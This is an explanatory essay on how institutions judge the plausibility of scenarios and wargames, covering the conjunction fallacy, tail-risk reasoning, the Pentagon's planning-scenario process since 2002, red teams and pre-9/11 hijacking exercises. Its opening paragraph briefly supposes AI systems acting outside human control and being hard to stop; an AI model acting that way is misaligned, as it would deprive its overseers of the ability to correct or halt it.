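# Plausibility standards for wargames and fictional scenarios in AI policy

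## Plausible, probable and useful scenarios

A scenario is a specific, invented account of how events might unfold, made to inform thinking or decisions. Armies have played out scenarios since the 1820s, and intelligence agencies, emergency planners, oil companies and campaigners write them too. They have recently become common in AI policy, where people want to prepare for events with little or no track record, such as AI systems that act outside human control and are hard to stop. Because anyone can invent a scenario, people who use them need a way to decide which ones deserve attention. Some institutions require scenarios to be plausible, while others accept unlikely disasters because the harm would be so great.

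Researchers disagree even about what a scenario is. *Defining scenario* (2018), a futures studies paper, treats the usefulness of scenarios as settled and much else about them as contested. *Scenarios* (Neill, Hinkle and Morgan, 2016), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research body, defines scenarios as invented but plausible chains of events that take place in the real world, three to twenty years from now. Under this definition, an implausible scenario isn't a scenario at all. A wider definition that doesn't require plausibility leaves open whether scenarios should be plausible.

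In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides, and the results of their moves shape what comes next. Deciding those results, such as whether a convoy got through or an ally signed, is called adjudication. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists the usual methods as expert rulings, player consensus, computer models and fixed rules. It adds that players must find the results believable whatever the method. So people judge plausibility at two points, first when the designers write the opening situation and again whenever an umpire rules on a move.

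A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants, often in assigned roles, respond to a scenario presented in stages. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US emergency management agency FEMA, distinguishes a basic form, in which the situation stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems, from an advanced form, in which pre-written messages change the situation during play. In practice, a wargame differs from a tabletop exercise in having an opponent who can think. William McCarty Little of the US Navy wrote in 1912 that a wargame's power lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". The distinction between wargames and tabletops is not sharp, since FEMA lets players' decisions affect the situation in an advanced tabletop and NATO accepts scripted messages in a wargame.

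People use wargames and scenarios to train, test a plan, explore a problem, warn or persuade. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) covers the first three and quotes Francis McHugh's 1966 advice to pick one main aim, either giving commanders practice in making decisions or giving them information for those decisions. FEMA calls games useful for validating plans, while NATO's handbook warns that they are not validation tools by themselves. Public scenarios about AI usually aim to warn or persuade. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, 2013) observes that quality criteria can follow from a scenario's intended function. A fire drill works even if nobody expects a fire, but a scenario meant to change a budget depends on some belief about how likely it is.

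### Possible, plausible, probable

An event is possible if nothing in logic or the known facts rules it out. It is plausible if some audience, given what it knows, judges that it could happen. Its probability is how likely it is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A large asteroid strike next year is possible, and an astronomer would call it plausible, but it is very improbable.

Plausibility depends on who is judging. In *Negotiating Plausibility*, Selin (2014) describes how people had to negotiate which futures were plausible in NanoFutures, an Arizona State University project on the social consequences of nanotechnology. *Understanding “plausibility”*, a paper on scenarios for new technologies, finds no consensus on what the word means and distinguishes two uses of plausibility: limiting which scenarios a project admits, and opening people up to futures they would otherwise ignore. Strict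 limits on scenarios will make the second harder.

Wargames are much more useful for judging plausibility than probability. According to the British handbook, a game can illustrate that something is plausible but cannot show that it is probable, because players choose differently each time and people can easily draw false lessons from a single run. Even for plausibility, one run shows only that those players and that umpire found the sequence of events acceptable.

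### The tests that recur

Institutions screen scenarios with much the same handful of tests, though they weigh them differently and seldom write them all down.

One standard of plausibility is consistency, both with known facts and within the story. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether twenty or more countries sign a binding safety agreement. The team discarded those of the 512 possible combinations of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten scenarios. One rejected combination had no safety agreement, a single developer at least a year ahead of all others, and an American lead over China of less than a year. These conditions contradict each other only if the leading developer is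 American, so the rejection assumed that it was. The team concedes that judgements of plausibility vary from person to person.

Another test is a credible chain of causes. Neill and colleagues allow no "leaps of faith" between steps and want assumptions about the enemy to rest on intelligence. Part of their reason is bureaucratic: without that link, they expect advocates to create enemy forces that justify a favoured weapon. (The Pentagon has its own history with the word "plausible".)

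Some institutions also set a minimum likelihood for scenarios, usually without giving a number. The British government, for example, excludes highly unlikely variations from its reasonable worst-case scenarios.

Scenario writers may exclude a future because it matters less to a decision, regardless of how likely it is. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it thought those futures unlikely. The three-to-twenty-year window in Neill and colleagues' definition is also based on relevance to decisions, since under three years is too short to change a force and beyond twenty there is little to decide today.

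A final test is whether the people who must act accept the scenario. According to the British handbook, even a successful game does good only if its sponsor accepts or considers the product. This test is odd because it depends on the audience rather than on what might happen. Sponsors can accept a scenario because it suits their budget or reject one because it embarrasses them.

### Why detail convinces

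If a scenario needs ten independent steps to happen in turn, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will still find each one plausible. For the whole scenario to have an even chance, each step would need to be about 93% likely.

Treating the steps of a scenario as independent is a simplification that can make the scenario look less likely than it is. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the first step has an 80% chance and makes each of the other nine 95% likely, the total is about 50%. Much of the disagreement over a long scenario is therefore about how strongly its steps depend on one another. Even so, adding a detail can never raise a scenario's probability, and lowers it unless that detail was certain to follow.

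The 11% also applies only to that exact story, not to its ending. If a banking collapse can happen in twenty mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, the collapse has a 20% chance. Finding flaws in one of those accounts therefore tells you fairly little about how likely a collapse is.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a general one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of Linda, who is 31, outspoken, a former philosophy student and once active against discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% chose it. In case students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not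 a feminist, the psychologists added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to that option, and 57% of a new group still rated the conjunction higher. When the question was posed as a $10 bet, 56% chose the conjunction. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the conjunction higher.

Their forecasting experiments are more relevant here. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the probability of certain events in 1983. Some were asked about a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and the geometric mean of their estimates was 2.2%. Others were asked about a California earthquake that causes such a flood, and their mean was 3.1%. In July they put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group put the chance of a complete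 suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47%. No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "suspension without an invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to elicit the error, and say that the results do not measure how common it is. Some wordings reduce it. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55, 65% gave the narrower group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did. Later evidence is a little mixed. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2021 repeat of a related experiment that found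 the effect again for Linda but not for a second character, James.

The Istanbul result is usually taken to show that the invasion made a good story and inflated the estimate. It could also mean that people who saw only the outcome could not think of how it might happen and guessed too low. The two groups' answers cannot both be right, but the data don't show which was further off. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors. They think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but they call it highly misleading to use a scenario as the main tool for estimating probability.

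### The unfamiliar and the improbable

Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, worried that people underestimate the probability of events when they lack a story about them. He made the point in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. SKMurphy's blog post *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints long passages. Schelling held that the American government expected trouble in December 1941 but expected the wrong move. He argued that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", and that their reasoning is circular. A contingency nobody has seriously considered looks strange, what looks strange seems improbable, and planners see no need to seriously consider what is improbable.

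Schelling also made a point about conditional probability. The attack was unlikely, and so was a Japanese war with the United States, but once Japan had decided on war, the attack hardly looked reckless. A planner who multiplies the two low probabilities and dismisses the result overlooks the useful number, which is how likely the attack was if war came. Schelling proposed that planners think about a wide range of contingencies to escape a "poverty of expectations". He conceded in the foreword that this seldom happens, because influential planners are also busy with budget hearings, alliances and public debate, all of which seem to need a few vivid dangers.

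The argument works against anyone who dismisses a scenario merely because it sounds odd, but it gives no way to choose among odd scenarios. Pearl Harbor is one strange contingency that happened, and nobody has counted the strange contingencies that planners in 1941 rightly ignored. Wohlstetter similarly observed that warning signs are easy to pick out after the event.

### Paying for unlikely disasters

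Outcomes with low probability and very large harm, known as tail risks, can be worth preparing for. If a disaster would cost 5 billion, a precaution that halves the loss would save 2.5 billion. If the precaution costs 10 million, it pays for itself on average when the probability of the disaster exceeds 0.4%, or one in 250. A planner can therefore think the disaster very unlikely and still be right to buy the precaution. If the precaution lasts ten years, the 0.4% covers the whole period, so a risk of about 0.04% a year is enough.

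The weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the probability. The precaution loses 7.5 million on average if the probability is 0.1% and gains 15 million if it is 1%, and for an event that has never happened there may be no sound way to tell which is closer. A small difference in estimates can reverse the decision. The Istanbul forecasters gave 0.14% for the bare outcome and 0.47% for the fuller story, and the break-even point lies between the two. Using this calculation, the group that judged the fuller story would have bought the precaution and the group that judged the bare outcome would have refused it, even though the fuller story is the less likely event.

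Another difficulty is that people can imagine an unlimited number of disasters, and a thousand precautions at 10 million each cost 10 billion. Adding up the probabilities gives planners some protection. No more than 250 mutually exclusive disasters can each have a 0.4% chance. If the disasters can coincide, 300 of them at 0.4% imply more than one 5-billion catastrophe in the period on average, which a planner can compare with the historical record. But the break-even probability falls as the stakes rise. For a loss of 5 trillion, the same precaution breaks even at one in 250,000, which no forecaster can distinguish from one in ten million. An author who can raise the stakes at will can therefore make any scenario pass the break-even test.

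A better defence is to favour precautions that help in many scenarios at once. Ten disasters with a probability of 0.05% each all fail the test individually, but one precaution that costs 10 million and halves the loss in all ten passes it.

Because the probabilities are unknown, some scenario planners assign none. Royal Dutch Shell's planners did this in the 1970s and 1980s, arguing that probabilities require a complete list of outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future. Crawford, a researcher at the University of Strathclyde, recounts how reviewers sort the main methods into one based on plausibility, one on preference and one on probability. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, looks for a theory behind the plausibility method in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be by an outcome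 instead of how likely it was. Rival outcomes can all be unsurprising, so planners can consider four futures without giving each a quarter of the probability. The drawback is that, on Shackle's scheme, a chain of events is about as surprising as its most surprising link. The ten-step story therefore doesn't become more surprising just by getting longer, whereas the 11% figure was meant to show that its probability falls as steps are added.

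Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, trace the history of both words and argue that treating them as an either/or choice has caused confusion and unproductive distinctions. They tentatively propose combining the two. One workable combination is to ask whether a particular story could happen, and how likely the whole class of events that end the same way is.

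### Judging influence

In the cases below, a scenario counts as having influenced a decision only if a document or a participant links the two. Scenario authors like to say that their work changed a decision, and the claim is easy to make because some decision always follows.

Some exercises leave such a link by design. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the American doctrine for emergency exercises, calls for an after-action report and an improvement plan that lists corrective actions for officials to track until they are resolved. Most games and nearly all published fiction leave no such record, so the evidence of their influence is mostly what people say later. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that its games had foreshadowed everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. He was well placed to know, but he was also complimenting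 his hosts, and he did not name a decision that the games had influenced.

The British handbook makes a much larger claim for a 1905 game about a war between Germany and France, which Major General J. M. Grierson ran over five months. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France fell before help arrived. The handbook credits the game with new mobilisation and cross-Channel plans, joint planning with Belgium, and the Entente Cordiale with France. The claim is believable for the cross-Channel plans, because the finding was specific, the new plans addressed it, and one of the game's architects made sure the results came up in Parliament. But the handbook cites no order or minute linking the game to those plans. The game cannot have led to the Entente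 Cordiale, which Britain and France signed in April 1904, the year before it was played.

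## The Pentagon's planning scenarios since 2002

Force planning means deciding what military forces and equipment a country should have years from now, without knowing which wars they will fight. Robert Gates, US defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, liked to say of the military's predictions since Vietnam, "We have never once gotten it right." The Pentagon therefore uses wargames and computer simulations of invented wars to test whether a proposed mix of ships, aircraft and troops could cope, and at what risk. It treats these scenarios as test cases, not forecasts. According to a summary by the Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, planning guidance for 1994 to 1999 already described its scenarios as plausible and illustrative, not predictive.

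In the 1990s, however, each armed service also made its own assumptions. According to GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, each service's analysis tended to favour the forces that service already preferred. If the Navy asked for more ships and the Air Force for more fighters, the secretary had no common basis for choosing, and meetings got stuck on whose assumptions were right. Officials told GAO that this frustrated Donald Rumsfeld, who was secretary when the Pentagon set up a joint scenario process in 2002. It called the process the Analytic Agenda, and in 2010 renamed it Support for Strategic Analysis. (A better-known argument about plausibility from the same year concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a military exercise.)

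Michael Fitzsimmons worked on the Pentagon's scenario process as a staff member and as a consultant, and he tells its history in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a U.S. Army War College monograph. He also drew on unattributed interviews with more than a dozen officials, so readers can't check some of his account. He says the founders wanted one common set of scenarios and data. They also wanted to cover a wider range of wars, because planning had rested mostly on the pairing of Iraq and North Korea. Finally, they wanted senior leaders to choose and approve the scenarios.

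### Who wrote the scenarios and who used them

Three offices ran the process, each adding detail. The Pentagon's policy office wrote the scenario itself, which set out the threat, American aims and the main assumptions. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote a concept of operations describing how the United States would fight and with which major units. The secretary's analysis office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), then worked out the numbers and types of units in enough detail for the services to run their campaign simulations. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied data on adversaries, and the services and regional commands contributed throughout. According to Neill and colleagues, the process produced 12 to 15 analysis-ready scenarios, updated every two years.

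The services started from these products when they studied what forces they needed, and used the studies to build and defend their budget requests. Separate guidance from the secretary told each service which threats it had to cover. *Why War Plans, Really?* (Gleckler 2015) explains that a war plan assumes the forces available now, whereas a planning scenario assumes the forces that the Pentagon expects to have at the end of its five-year budget programme. Planners must project the enemy's forces to the same date, or they will test a future US force against the enemy's current one.

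Gleckler also gives the official standard that scenarios should rest on challenges that are "plausible (though not necessarily the most likely)". This let the Pentagon study an improbable war without predicting it. His example of what the standard should exclude is a set of plans for a naval showdown between the United States and Germany, which a US Navy board was still presenting in 1916. The plans did not explain why Britain, then at war with Germany, would stand aside. Readers can see that this causal step is missing without estimating the scenario's probability.

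Other countries use similar standards but manage them differently. In Britain, Neill and colleagues report, a policy team in the Ministry of Defence is responsible for the scenarios, and a committee with members from every service oversees them twice a year. The ministry reviews the set annually, but big changes usually come only with a new government or a shock such as the September 11 attacks. In South Korea, the state defence institute that commissioned the study appeared to rank scenarios by its own judgement of priority and likelihood, without much input from intelligence or senior leaders. Neill and colleagues presented the American and British systems as successes for the institute to copy, and credited senior leaders with championing them. The study was published in February 2016, after two of the three American offices had largely stopped producing their share of the scenarios.

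### How agreement narrowed the scenarios

Fitzsimmons describes six dilemmas that the process never resolved. The first is whether scenarios must be likely or only plausible. Officially, they only had to be plausible, but participants kept arguing about how likely a war had to be to deserve planning. Fitzsimmons thinks neither question has a verifiable answer, writing that "everyone has an opinion, and few can be disproved."

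He gives a small example: whether an ally would provide a certain percentage of the ramp space (aircraft parking) at a commercial airport. A detailed simulation needs a figure. Planners can measure the ramp, but they can't check how much of it a foreign government would agree to provide in an imaginary crisis ten years away. If one planner says 20% and another says 60%, both figures are plausible, so the standard gives no basis for choosing between them. The choice may still affect budgets, since more space makes land-based fighters look more useful and less space helps the case for aircraft carriers. An officer whose service is hurt by the figure therefore has a reason to contest it, and no evidence can prove that officer wrong.

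A detailed scenario contains many such figures. If 100 assumptions are open to challenge and each has a 5% chance of provoking a serious objection, the expected number of disputes is five, and the chance of having none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but delays did occur. Officials told GAO that building and approving the most detailed product for a single threat took one to two years.

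Since no fact could end these disputes, the participants had to end them by agreement. One easy way is to give everybody something. If the Army and the Marines both want a mission, Fitzsimmons explains, the scenario assigns some forces from each. Another is to fall back on something the participants have already accepted, such as published doctrine. Swarming drones might be the best way to attack a target, but if current doctrine doesn't cover them, the planners choose another method. Both compromises reduce objections, but neither makes the scenario more plausible.

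Scenarios therefore had to win consensus as well as meet the official plausibility standard, and consensus was the stricter test. Unfamiliar ideas had the most trouble winning agreement because their advocates had no doctrine or approved estimate to cite. Schelling's worry that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable applies here even if every planner is open-minded, because a participant can privately think a strange scenario quite possible and still prefer an ordinary one that others will accept.

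The managers of the process tried to calm these arguments by saying that the scenarios were only starting points for analysis. Fitzsimmons thinks the participants fought anyway because the starting points too often became the end points. Writing the scenarios took time and staff that the Pentagon needed to analyse them. Officials told GAO that the services used their role in the drafting to get their favoured forces into the common starting point. The services then departed from it very little, so their studies supported the forces already in their budgets.

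The Pentagon disputed part of this, telling GAO that the process required coordination, not consensus. GAO answered that it had reported a desire for consensus, not a rule, and that the Pentagon's own 2016 guidance had listed the "degree of consensus" as something to reform. The distinction matters less than it seems, because an office that can delay a product for months has a good deal of power even without a formal veto.

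A likelihood standard probably would not have worked better by itself. The services could have argued over whether a war had a 2% or a 5% chance as endlessly as they argued over ramp space. It would also have given planners a reason to drop the unusual wars that the process existed to include. A plausibility standard can catch a broken story like the 1916 plan, but it cannot settle the small assumptions. Somebody has to decide those, or the analysts have to try several values and see whether the answer changes.

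### The other dilemmas and the attempted repairs

The first generation of scenarios named key variables and gave alternative settings for them, so that analysts could vary an assumption instead of agreeing on it. In 2005 the policy office shortened the scenarios and dropped the alternatives, because its officials thought the detail had encouraged false precision and analysts weren't using the alternatives anyway. Some participants saw this as conceding defeat, because varying the assumptions was the planning process's main way of dealing with uncertainty.

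The episode is an example of Fitzsimmons's second dilemma, whether to study a few wars in depth or many in outline. The Pentagon tended to favour depth. The third dilemma concerns speed. Scenarios took longer when they were more detailed and involved more offices, and a new request from the secretary disrupted the timetable. The fourth is the conflict between collaboration and new ideas, which the drone example illustrates.

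The last two dilemmas are about authority. Civilian officials and military officers disagreed over who should write the imaginary battle plans, until the policy office gave most of that work to the Joint Staff. Scenarios also competed with real war plans. Gleckler notes that working groups on future strategy tended to use current war plans, which had more prestige because commanders had written them on orders from senior leaders. Advocates could then protect a favoured weapon by saying that the war plan required it.

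Fitzsimmons's history describes several rounds of fixes to the process. Officials added smaller conflicts to the set of scenarios, took early choices to a committee under the deputy secretary, and built three alternative futures in which several crises overlapped over about a decade. By some accounts, the process was most influential around 2009 and 2010, when the Pentagon used those futures as the basis for new guidance on how many conflicts its forces should be able to handle at once.

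### What reached the secretary

The best test of the joint scenarios came in 2011, when the Pentagon had to decide which missions it could still afford. President Obama had asked for $400 billion in savings over ten years, and Congress then imposed slightly larger cuts. The scenarios were meant for this sort of decision, but the Joint Staff and CAPE, which both helped run the scenario process, used current operations and war plans in their rival analyses for the review. Editors removed every reference to the scenarios from the planning guidance that Leon Panetta, Gates's successor, issued that year. A later working group used them a little, but many participants, especially the regional commanders, doubted their validity. The review ended with a tabletop wargame whose scenarios came from several sources. Fitzsimmons judges that the joint scenarios had little influence on the resulting strategy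 and budget.

He adds that Rumsfeld, Gates and Panetta never mention the process in their memoirs. This is weaker evidence, because secretaries write memoirs about wars and presidents, much of the scenario work is secret, and plenty of useful staff work goes unmentioned. But the omission fits with how Gates handled three documents on the combined futures that the staff sent him for signature between the summer of 2010 and the spring of 2011. His deputy signed all three.

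Christine Fox, the director of CAPE, decided in 2011 to stop producing the most detailed data sets. According to Fitzsimmons, one reason was a belief that the simulations needed so many assumptions that even the modellers could not fully understand the results. Many also believed that the services were using the complexity to justify what they already wanted. The Joint Staff stopped writing concepts of operations for the process in 2015, and in March 2018 it retired all existing ones.

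Congress had meanwhile asked for an outside assessment, which Paul Davis of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, delivered in 2016. *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* recommended simpler models, lower-resolution analysis and more human wargaming. Fitzsimmons's *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy* (2018) quotes Davis's verdict on senior leaders: "They have not been well served by analysis that suppresses uncertainty." Consensus can suppress uncertainty too, because when a committee settles on one figure for ramp space, the people who read the results no longer see that the figure was in doubt.

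GAO reached similar conclusions in 2019. The products were cumbersome and out of date, the services seldom tested key assumptions, and the Pentagon had no body that compared forces across services. For instance, all four services tended to assume that their units would be highly ready when war came, although GAO had reported that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more. Service officials said they had few analysts and could change their budgets only slightly from year to year, so they rarely explored alternatives without orders. GAO also cited a 2016 Pentagon memorandum that attributed the large shifts in spending since the Cold War to wars and budget cuts, not to this process.

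GAO's report describes one case in which testing an assumption proved useful. The Air Force compared different rates of buying F-35 fighters with spending on munitions and base defence. It found that holding the F-35 rate steady and spending the savings on munitions would reduce risk more than buying fighters faster. The Pentagon replied that the services routinely do such tests for internal use. That may be true, but tests the services don't share do little to help a secretary choose between them.

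### The case for shared assumptions

The Pentagon told GAO that the process was fundamentally sound but poorly implemented. This view has merit. All four services said they needed the scenarios and concepts and still used even the outdated ones in their budgets. Fitzsimmons, a critic of the process, thinks it worked well for decisions about particular weapons and programmes, where analysts need detail and a programme benefits from a link to official estimates. He also credits it with widening the range of scenarios over its first decade and with building expertise and working relationships across offices.

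The effects of the process's decay are also evidence of its value. The services began to adapt the old concepts on their own, and officials at CAPE and the policy office told GAO that their results were no longer comparable. One of the Navy's most senior analysts wrote after the 2014 defence review that joint analysis "has actually gone backward over the last several years". The common scenarios had not forced hard choices, but without them the Pentagon was returning to the problem that had frustrated Rumsfeld.

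This is a strong argument for common assumptions but a weaker one for agreed assumptions. Two studies are comparable if both use 40% of the ramp space, whether a committee negotiated that figure or an official chose it. Fitzsimmons accepts the distinction and calls seeking consensus potentially "pernicious", but he doubts that the Pentagon can easily get common assumptions without agreement. The services hold the expertise and are unlikely to respect a figure they did not help set, so they might ignore an imposed assumption even if it was quicker to set and bolder.

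He proposed splitting the work. The Joint Staff would write detailed scenarios for weapons and programmes, starting from real war plans. For questions of strategy, the policy office and others would adapt or invent scenarios as needed, without formal approval. Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019), in *The U.S. Department of Defense’s Planning Process*, a RAND study for the Army, were less critical of the existing system. They found that it was slow and tended to settle on single approved solutions, but was not "broken". They proposed a "scenario skunkworks", a small team that would constantly produce rough scenarios and pass on the promising ones for full study. Both proposals would keep the demanding approval process for a few scenarios and drop it for the rest.

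### What replaced the process

In April 2021 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the creation of an Analysis Working Group to guide the Pentagon's analysis. A February 2022 memorandum set standards for studies that support major decisions. According to GAO's summary, a study should include at least one case built on the common starting point, which includes scenarios that the policy chief has approved. It is also expected to include cases that differ from that starting point. Analysts must offer several options, point out the key assumptions and test how results change if a new technology performs better or worse than hoped.

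Under these rules, the shared case makes studies comparable, and the additional cases allow ideas that a committee would reject. GAO has closed all three of its 2019 recommendations as implemented. That means the Pentagon issued the guidance and set up the group, but it doesn't show that the studies have become bolder. GAO also noted that keeping the scenarios up to date would take sustained attention.

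The services had also begun to rebuild common scenarios themselves. An article in the online defence journal War on the Rocks describes the Joint Force Operating Scenario, which the six military services and Special Operations Command have developed since 2019 to test new concepts and the size of their forces. The article urged the incoming administration to formalize it. A shared scenario should help with comparison, but the services still choose which futures to plan for.

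### Red teams and force-design games in 2026

Gerber (2026) argues in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that the American military has mostly stopped testing the assumptions behind its scenarios. The article is about red teams, people assigned to attack their own side's assumptions. The Army founded a school for them in 2004, after the planning failures in Iraq, and closed it in 2021. Gerber served on the red team at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2012 and 2013, when the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team challenged both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives, but nobody had ordered plans for them, and no rule required planners to show them to decision-makers.

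The Taliban took Kabul in 2021 and Assad held on until December 2024, so the red team was right both times. But a former member chose these two cases, and Gerber does not say how often the team's challenges were wrong. Gerber's argument about procedure is stronger. Since 2015, American intelligence agencies have had to name their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they rejected those alternatives. Gerber wants planners to do the same with red-team findings. The advocate of a strange scenario would then not need everyone's agreement, and a planner who rejected it would have to give a written reason.

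Ambler, Nix and Reese (2026), in *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs*, point out that the Marine Corps ran twenty major wargames in two years for its redesign, yet neither the Corps nor the Pentagon has ever codified the order of such games. They propose a fixed sequence of five. The first game is for determining whether a new problem is coming, the second whether a concept exists to deal with it, and the third where today's forces fall short. The fourth is for turning those gaps into requirements, and the fifth for comparing solutions. The proposal excludes new equipment from the third game so that players don't fix on a favourite weapon before they understand the problem.

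The proposal would make it easier to trace a requirement back to the game that produced it. It still relies on adjudicators who can judge arguments about a war ten or twenty years away, so the dispute over ramp space could recur over an umpire's ruling. Ambler and colleagues concede that some stages must rely on opinion instead of experience. They quote Rear Admiral Ernest King, who said in 1935 that the Navy's wargame rules for aircraft reflected opinion as much as experience, because nobody had yet tested naval aviation in war.

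The pressures that narrowed the scenarios can also affect games. Pettyjohn and Shlapak (2016), in *Gaming the System*, warned that tying game results to budgets could make games more conservative, since players would hesitate to criticise their own service's programmes. Wong and Heath (2021), both experienced wargamers, said in *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?* that there was little or no empirical research showing that wargames improve learning or creative thinking. They also said that the Pentagon's games might cluster around a few expected scenarios, and wanted the Pentagon to check.

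Who designs the games matters more now that the Pentagon has abolished its joint system for approving equipment requirements. Ambler and colleagues report that each service now validates its own requirements, in line with a list of joint problems. Outside institutes are also supplying games. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rebuilding the U.S. Air Force for Multi-Theater Conflict* (2026) reports that the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research group, ran a three-day wargame in June 2026 to stress-test a notional Air Force of 2036. In November, Janes' *Wargames underscore value of hedge or tailored forces touted by CNO* reported that games at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, had shown the worth of the tailored naval forces that the Navy's top officer was promoting. Both institutes' games may have been sound, but a defense secretary with money for only one of the two forces could not use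 them to choose unless they assumed the same enemy, year and help from allies.

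## Two American military exercises in 2001 and 2002

The staff who run a military exercise can remove an awkward event in a day, while the Pentagon's planning committees could take months to agree to drop an awkward assumption from a scenario. American officers removed such an event before one exercise in 2001 and during another in 2002. Both times they objected that the event was unrealistic, but they also had practical reasons for wanting it gone.

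### The hijacked airliner, April 2001

In spring 2001 the staff of the Joint Chiefs were planning an exercise called Positive Force. According to CBS News' *Military Mulled Terror Plane Drill*, it was meant to help military leaders handle a crisis after an accident or attack had disabled the Pentagon's operations centres. Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that defends the continent's airspace, suggested that the exercise include terrorists hijacking an airliner and flying it into the Pentagon. The planners rejected the suggestion. Five months later, on September 11, al-Qaeda hijackers flew American Airlines Flight 77 into the building.

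The proposal became public in April 2004, when the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, released an email by Terry Ropes, a special operations officer who had been on temporary assignment at NORAD. Ropes had written it to colleagues a week after the attacks. The Mail & Guardian's *'Unrealistic' war game pooh-poohed before 9/11* (2004) quotes the main passage, in which Ropes wrote that Pacific Command thought the event would draw attention away from its own aims for the exercise, and that officers on the Joint Staff rejected it as "too unrealistic". Bender's *Pentagon crash 'too unrealistic'* (2004) explains that Pacific Command had a say because it was overseeing a simulated war with North Korea.

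A Pentagon spokesman, Dan Hetlage, confirmed the story to Bender but gave a slightly different reason. He said the event "would have become a whole exercise in and of itself", and that planners did not think it practicable. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, included both of the email's reasons in its final report.

The accounts differ on the event's purpose. CBS's sources described it as background to explain why the operations centres were out of action. If so, a fire would have worked just as well, and the planners lost little by dropping the event. Bender and the Commission describe it as a test of air defence, in which case the NORAD officers were asking for something the exercise wasn't built to do. "Too unrealistic" could mean either that terrorists would never do this or that the staff couldn't play it properly alongside a Korean war. Hetlage's word "practicable"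 fits the second meaning better.

### The hijackings NORAD did practise

The email embarrassed the White House because President Bush had just said that nobody in the government could envision people flying planes into buildings on such a scale. NORAD had in fact practised something close to it. A *USA Today* story, reprinted by the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky (2004), a Democratic critic of Bush, describes regional drills from the two years before the attacks in which hijackers used airliners as weapons. One imagined target was the World Trade Center. In another drill, fighters carried out a mock shootdown over the Atlantic of a jet supposedly full of chemical poisons. (NORAD also stated in 2004 that it had never practised hijackings with the intent of lethal engagement, which is hard to square with a mock shootdown.)

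In nearly all these drills the hijacked plane came from abroad. In the Associated Press' *NORAD Trained for Hijacking Event Before Terrorist Attacks* (2001), General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, said this was because domestic hijackings were rare and the command trusted airport security to prevent them. NORAD's job at the time was also to watch for aircraft from other countries. The command planned one drill in July 2001 with hijacked flights from Utah and Washington state, but there fighters escorted the planes to airfields in Canada and Alaska. NORAD had imagined both an airliner used as a weapon and a hijacking that began in the United States, but said that no exercise had matched the events of September 11.

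### What the 9/11 Commission concluded about imagination

*Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report (2004), describes failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The commissioners found a failure of imagination even though some officials had considered suicide hijackings. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among the ways Osama bin Laden might attack. They judged it unlikely because it would give him no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. That reasoning made sense if al-Qaeda wanted to bargain, but nobody checked whether it did. The CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijacking scenarios.

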